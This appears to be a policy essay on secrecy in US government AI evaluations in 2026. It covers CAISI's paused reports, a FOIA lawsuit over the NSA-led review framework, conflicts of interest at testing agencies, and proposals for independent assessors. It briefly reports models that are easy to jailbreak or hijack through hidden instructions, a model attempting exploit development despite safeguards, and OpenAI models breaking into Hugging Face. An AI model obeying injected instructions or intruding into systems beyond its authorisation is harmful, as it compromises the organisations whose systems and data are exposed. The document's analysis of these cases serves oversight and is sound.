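CAISI's evaluations of the Chinese developer DeepSeek show how much an unclassified report can tell outsiders. In September 2025 the centre announced, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, it had compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The widest gaps were in software engineering and cybersecurity. The DeepSeek models were also much easier to jailbreak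 and to hijack. (An attacker hijacks an AI agent by hiding instructions in material that it reads.)

CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI published scores on nine benchmarks, two of which used questions it kept private.

A business choosing a model could learn from these reports that DeepSeek was easier to hijack and, despite its reputation, often more expensive to use. Researchers could rerun the public benchmarks and dispute the scores. But even before the halt, outsiders learned the most about models the government wanted them to avoid, and American models appeared mainly as a comparison. CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations but seems to have published no full report on an unreleased American model since the joint tests with Britain in late 2024.

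### The halt in June 2026

On June 9, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story and names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The Journal, citing unnamed sources, linked the pause to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. Rivalry between agencies may also have played a part, since some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

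The pause outlasted the reason reported for it. The White House finished its testing framework by August 1, but *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported on November 8 that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. Nobody seems to have announced an end to the pause since then, so it was probably still in effect in early December.

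It was never a complete silence, though. NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. In July the centre and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, quoted their finding in an August letter to the Commerce Department: the model's safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". In the same letter, Khanna (2026) complained that the centre was no longer publishing results on how Chinese models manipulate their output. In late November the centre also released a draft guide to measuring uplift and asked for comments by February 22, as announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.)

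The centre still published some findings on Chinese models and some guidance on methods, but apparently nothing on new American models. This is hard to reconcile with the reported reason, which was security. Anyone looking for help with a cyberattack would want to know that Kimi K3's safeguards are weak, so if security required silence about American models, it presumably required silence about that too. A more charitable explanation is that American developers share unreleased models in confidence, while the centre can test released Chinese models without asking anyone.

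Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, still publishes general findings on leading models while holding back the details it considers dangerous.

### Letters from Congress

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on June 26. He welcomed the NSA's expertise but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

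Five Democratic senators followed on August 3: Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner. They were responding to the June export controls on Anthropic's models and the request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). They called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable", according to MeriTalk. They asked how officials decide that a model threatens national security, which agencies make that decision, and whether independent experts take part.

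In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026), senators asked for an unclassified response within 30 days, "with a classified annex if necessary". This format is sensible because officials could describe the procedure in public and put the threshold in the annex, and they would have to decide which facts needed protection.

No reply to either letter appears to be public. Officials may have answered privately or given a classified briefing. Warner is one of the legislators most likely to receive such a briefing because he is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, yet the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) complained about the administration's "opaque standards". Individual senators can do little if officials ignore them, but a committee can issue a subpoena, and Democrats will chair the committees from January.

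### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the text of the August framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the framework (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). It filed under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. The group also requested similar records on GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for information about software flaws.

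The Office of the National Cyber Director said it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources. The Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau missed the ten-day deadline for deciding whether to speed up the request. The fourth agency, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the group to resubmit its request by another route.

The group sued all four on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) sought only the rules around the classified benchmarks and the threshold, not the benchmarks or the threshold themselves. The group also asked for a preliminary injunction requiring the agencies to release the records by September 30. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argued that the request was urgent because each new model passes through the review before anyone can examine the rules, and because California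 legislators had to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. The group cited earlier cases in which judges had ordered agencies to hurry, including one from 2006 about the legal justification for warrantless wiretapping.

By mid-September the science office had released 132 pages, nearly all of them blanked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the first page revealed little except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, took part in the discussion. On September 15 the group narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the two sides reached an agreement that month, but that the administration still declined to release the key documents.

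The refusal came on October 30. Writing for all four agencies, the cyber director's office withheld 30 records, 60 pages in all, and said that it could not release any part of them. It had to supply a list describing each record and the reason for withholding it, which lawyers call a Vaughn index. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) sets out the contents:

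| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming "trusted partners" who could use a model early, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified. Applying it to the framework is surprising, because in August a White House official had implied that the framework was unclassified. The framework may contain some classified passages, or officials may have classified it later. Obama's order lets officials classify a document after someone has requested it, if a senior official directs the decision. The cyber director's office wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage", which matches neither the order's "serious damage" for Secret nor its "exceptionally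 grave damage" for Top Secret. If the draft that three companies reviewed in July was classified, the employees who read it needed clearances.

Exemption 3 applies when another law requires secrecy. The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects cyber threat information that companies share with the government. That protection doesn't obviously cover a policy the government wrote itself.

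Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. The government says the names of the trusted partners came from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. This is probably its best argument for withholding the messages, although outsiders have a strong interest in knowing who gets the most capable models early.

Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president. It suits a draft order much better than a final policy that agencies already apply. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of a presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had circulated the final version widely within the government.

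Judges usually defer to agencies on classification, so Protect Democracy may not get the whole framework. But agencies must release any part they can reasonably separate from the secrets. All seven pages are unlikely to be sensitive, because the executive order already made the 30-day review and the trusted partners public. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the withholding. Even if the group loses, agencies cannot use the Act to withhold records from Congress.

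### The case for silence

Supporters of secrecy can point out that attackers could learn from a published score which model to seek, and that the risk is greatest before the developer has fixed the problem. But developers and independent testers already publish many scores, so one more may give attackers little new information. A score from a classified test would give them more if the test measured dangerous abilities better than the public ones do.

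Hickok (2026) criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. That justifies keeping the tasks secret, but hardly justifies withholding how many attempts each model gets.

Confidentiality may also keep developers cooperating. Testing is voluntary, and a company might stop submitting unreleased models if publishing a bad result could hurt a launch.

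All these arguments concern tests and results. They give almost no reason to hide the procedure, such as who reviews a model, how a company qualifies as a trusted partner, or what a developer can do about a mistake.

### The case for disclosure

Buyers need to know what a government test covered. A hospital might hear that a model has been through federal review and assume it is safe to connect to patient records. Campus Technology notes that customers will not know which tests officials ran, what counted as a pass, or how models compare.

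Researchers need enough detail about the government's tests to find gaps in them. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report within about six weeks. In the same period, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 transcripts of AI agents' activity. Protect Democracy argued that these evaluators still can't tell whether the government's review tests for the same failure. The evaluators might spend months duplicating a secret test, or wrongly assume that the government has covered a problem.

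Voters and legislators need to judge whether officials treat companies fairly. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, but outsiders cannot check whether a trusted partner got it for its role in cyber defence or for its political connections. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". There is no public evidence that officials have abused the process, but the secrecy would make abuse hard for outsiders to detect.

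The Associated Press compared AI testing with car crash tests, whose results the government shares with the public. The comparison is only partly fair, because a score for weapons knowledge, unlike a crash rating, might help an attacker. But it still supports publishing the standards. Hickok adds that few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI for their use. An American company might therefore gain little abroad from passing a test that its customers can't examine.

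### Ways to publish part of the evidence

| Method | What outsiders learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Results for a named model, some months later | Buyers get them too late |
| Aggregate figures | How many models the agency tested and flagged | Small numbers can identify a company |
| Published methods with secret questions | How the test works and how the agency scores it | Nobody outside can check the questions |
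| Review by cleared officials | Whether a reviewer thinks the process is sound | The reviewer may be unable to explain why |

The delay before publishing a closed model's scores could be fairly short. If CAISI is right that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by about eight months, an open model with roughly the same general ability appears about eight months after a leading closed one. Attackers can then download something similar, so they learn much less from the closed model's score. Khanna said China's lag might be only three to six months. Open models could lag further in a particular dangerous skill, so an agency would have to check that before publishing each score. Testers would have to keep the test questions secret for as long as they used them.

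Aggregate figures can reveal the result for a single model. Suppose an agency reports in March that it has flagged two of seven models, and in April that it has flagged three of eight. Anyone who knows which model was added in April can infer that the agency flagged it. Annual totals would make this harder. They could show how many models the agency tested, how many it flagged and how many their developers then changed, which would be far more than the NSA publishes now.

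NIST already combines published methods with secret questions. In July it announced the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data that developers have not seen, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Scale's DualChem benchmark takes the same approach. The NSA could similarly publish the number of attempts, the computing budget and the tools it allows, without releasing any tasks. Readers could then judge the test's design, though not whether the testers had followed it.

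That check requires someone with a clearance. Members of Congress can see classified information because of their office, but they rely on cleared staff to read technical reports. Hickok points out that the executive order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress. Congressional review can also leave the public uninformed. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he couldn't explain why. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked classified documents.

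An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, could read the classified material and publish a conclusion. The NSA's inspector general already issues unclassified reports, and could check each year whether the director had applied the same threshold to every company and report the answer without revealing the threshold. However, presidents can remove inspectors general, and Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, is better protected because the president can't dismiss its head on his own. But the order gives the GAO no role, and intelligence agencies have often resisted its audits, so Congress would probably have to write its access into law.

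## When the testing agency also uses the models

The agencies with the expertise to test whether a model can help with weapons or hacking also build weapons and hack, so they often want to use the models they test. If a weapons laboratory finds that a model is good at bomb physics, it has a danger to report, but its own designers also have a use for the model.

Congress once faced a similar conflict over nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission built weapons, promoted civilian reactors and judged whether those reactors were safe. Critics argued that it could not be strict with an industry it was trying to build up. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Nobody has made a similar split for AI testing.

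### The weapons laboratories as customers

Los Alamos has tested OpenAI's models and has also been a customer of the company. The NNSA (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's o-series reasoning models were running on the Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three weapons laboratories, share the machine for work such as studying how plutonium ages. The NNSA also wrote that Los Alamos had helped assess the reasoning of OpenAI's models, and that the national laboratories used those models for hundreds of applications.

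The NNSA wants to use AI more widely. In December 2025, it sent AI companies a request for information, seeking help from the industry whose models it tests. According to ExchangeMonitor, the aim was to integrate AI into the agency's "critical operations", and the request covered classified computing, forms of partnership and preparing data to train AI.

The companies gain from these partnerships too. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that developers are running short of good training data, while the laboratories hold decades of scientific records and can generate more with simulations. Congress has given the Energy Department $150 million to bring the laboratories and industry together. If a laboratory's data made a model better at weapons work, the laboratory's testers would have to report a problem their own employer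 had helped cause.

The NNSA does have some internal separation. The official who defended the Claude tests in 2024 worked on counterterrorism and counterproliferation, and a different part of the agency maintains the weapons. But both parts answer to the same administrator.

### The NSA and Claude Mythos

The NSA's conflict of interest is sharper because it may use the same capabilities it tests. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, June 2026) relayed a report that the agency was using Mythos to attack foreign systems and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency.

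Officials also used the model against the government's own networks. The Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner told a hearing the model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. The headline mentions only vulnerabilities, a weaker claim than a break-in, and Warner's account was secondhand. The NSA declined to comment.

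Rudd commands people who want the best hacking models. As NSA director, he also decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as covered frontier models and need a review.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which has spent most of 2026 in a legal fight with Anthropic. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the early chronology from the court's opinion.

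| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts |
| February 24 | He gives Anthropic three days to accept such terms |
| February 26 | Anthropic refuses |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally finds that Claude is a supply chain risk |
| March 6 | The department orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
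| By May | The NSA is testing Mythos |
| August | A judge in San Francisco strikes down a parallel designation |
| September 25 | An appeals court in Washington upholds the March 3 finding |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk," a label more typically assigned to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). During the Pentagon's ultimatum, the company also faced the threat of the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to make developers report their test results (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*).

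The two courts disagreed about the government's motives. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that San Francisco judge Rita Lin found the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company. The appeals court, ruling 2–1 on a designation under a different law, rejected the retaliation claim. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation.

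Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials backed the petition (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The court does not seem to have ruled on the petition by early December, so the label still stands.

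The department has moved to Anthropic's competitors. The 180 days ran out on September 2, but more than a week later officials were still moving classified work off Claude and expected to finish by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). ChatGPT and Grok had just joined Google's Gemini in the Pentagon's AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The NSA may therefore have to rate new models from three companies that supply its parent department and from a fourth that the department is fighting in court.

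### How a result could be biased

A biased tester could favour one company over another without falsifying any scores. In the earlier example, a model that succeeded on 5% of its attempts was very likely to break in at least once in 50 attempts. With only five attempts, its chance falls to about 23%. If a team gave a valued supplier's model five attempts and a disfavoured company's model 50, it would probably clear the first and flag the second, even if the two were equally dangerous. The team could get much the same effect by giving one model better tools or working harder on its prompts.

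Testers might be lenient because a bad result could delay a model their colleagues are waiting for, or damage relations with a company whose engineers work nearby. They might also be harsh because their superiors want leverage over a company that refuses certain contract terms. The threat of a harsh result could be enough to make the company accept them.

Another problem is that an agency might not disclose a model's ability because it wants to use it. The NSA reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for about five years and used it for spying. After hackers published the NSA's tool for exploiting it in 2017, others used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. The government has a process for deciding which software flaws to report to their makers, but no published process seems to cover the abilities of AI models.

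An agency could sometimes tell the developer about such an ability and still preserve it, by letting the company add safeguards to the public version and keeping an unrestricted copy for itself. The temptation to keep quiet is greater with software flaws that a model finds, because they stop being useful to spies once someone patches them. An agency might also gain from exaggerating a model's danger, since a delayed release would leave the agency among the model's few users.

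### What evidence of bias exists

No public evidence shows that a government tester changed or hid the result of a classified evaluation to suit the agency's own interests. That is only slightly reassuring, because outsiders would be unlikely to see such evidence if it existed. Hickok points out that government decisions on drugs, vehicles and environmental permits involve some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can later review. Outsiders could search those records for favouritism, but they have nothing similar for the NSA's benchmark.

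The argument that Anthropic was treated harshly rests mainly on Lin's ruling, which concerned contracts rather than testing, and the appeals court saw the parallel designation differently. The June export controls also applied to Anthropic first. More than 100 cybersecurity experts objected that Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, the Associated Press reported. But two weeks later OpenAI limited its own new model to customers the administration had approved, so Anthropic was not the only target.

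The same episode suggests that agencies don't always protect models they like. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, described strong demand for the model among agencies. Two weeks later, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported that the restrictions had cut off some of the NSA's own users despite this demand.

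Los Alamos' study of o1 is the closest thing to a published test by a laboratory that was also a customer. The researchers reported the models' failures openly and made only modest claims about uplift. The study doesn't seem written to please a supplier, but nothing in it threatened the laboratory's access to the model.

Agencies could guard against bias while still both testing and using the models. They could hide the developer's name from the people who grade the answers, and fix the number of attempts before the model arrives. An inspector general could then compare how testers treated the agency's suppliers with how they treated other companies.

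### Why users may be the best testers

People who work with a model every day learn things that a two-week test can miss. If Mythos did find flaws in classified networks, the NSA learned more about the model's abilities from that than it could have from a simulated company network. The developer's engineers also help get the best work out of a model, and cleared testers usually lack that help.

A second set of experts would be expensive, and for weapon design it may not exist. Almost everyone who can grade a model's answers about weapon design works or has worked for a weapons programme. The government could move some of them to a separate agency, but they would lose touch with current work, and the weapons programme would have fewer experts.

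This is a good argument for letting users take part in tests, but not for letting their agency alone decide what the results mean. Daily use can also mislead. A physicist who finds a model helpful with plutonium has learned that it helps physicists, but the test is partly meant to measure how much it helps people with far less training. A physicist with an unrestricted version would also learn little about the safeguards on the public one.

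### A weak civilian counterpart

CAISI doesn't design weapons or break into foreign networks, so it is the obvious counterweight to the agencies that do. But it gets only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the AP story carried by ABC News. One NNSA award for modernising the agency's computer systems is nearly three times CAISI's annual budget, although part of that money is for wildfire maps.

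The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. Other staff have left, and the centre has published little since June.

Two former government officials told the AP anonymously that officials at the centre were also recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees might soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Supporters say that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

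The supporters have a point, since a centre with $10 million and no permanent director is easy for larger agencies to ignore. But the White House could request more money for the centre without supervising its findings. Informal supervision is worse, because an instruction given in a phone call leaves little for Congress or an inspector general to examine. Supervision also makes CAISSI a poorer check on the Defense Department, since the White House would influence both and has taken a side in the dispute with Anthropic.

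### Bringing in outside assessors

In October 2026 a paper from the Federation of American Scientists proposed a different check on the NSA. Its author, Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch mistakes. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, notes that officials must consult the Commerce Department and White House advisers on the threshold. But those advisers are not required to check the NSA's decisions.

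Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. She names four candidates:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute

Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors check the security of cloud services for the government.

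Liu concedes that this would take time and money but calls the cost "manageable", because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. She is probably right about the money. If each assessor cost $500,000 a year with overheads (an invented figure), a team of ten would cost $5 million, which is half of CAISSI's budget but a tiny sum for the Defense Department. Staff may be scarcer than money, because Congress has long limited how much work the department can buy from such centres.

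The delay depends on what the assessors check. Repeating every model's test would use up much of the 30-day window. The assessors could instead examine the benchmark and the threshold before any model arrived, then review a sample of finished tests. This would not delay developers, and the assessors could still find a broken task or an uneven number of attempts.

Independence is the weakest part of the proposal. Liu is right that the centres don't depend on developers' money, since their agreements restrict outside work, but they do depend on Defense Department money, and the NSA itself sponsors the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The centres' existing relationships with the benchmarking agencies are an advantage for access and expertise, as Liu argues, but a centre whose sponsor reviews its agreement every five years has a reason to be lenient. The NNSA's weapons laboratories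 are research centres of the same legal type, and they have still become enthusiastic users of AI.

The Federation of American Scientists has published two other proposals that avoid some of this problem. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new research centre under the Commerce Department, which could recruit from the same pool as industry. The centre would be independent of the NSA, but it would need years to get cleared buildings and staff. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators so that developers no longer choose and pay their own. This would reduce companies' influence, which is a smaller concern when an intelligence agency runs the test.

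A quicker fix would be to keep Liu's assessors but have the Commerce Department pay them. The department has some experience of sponsoring a research centre, because its agency NIST set one up for cybersecurity in 2014, run by MITRE. It could exclude the centre that the NSA sponsors, and Congress could require the assessors to send their classified report to the intelligence committees and the NSA at the same time. The NSA's director could still overrule the assessors, but the committees, which are outside the Defense Department, would know.
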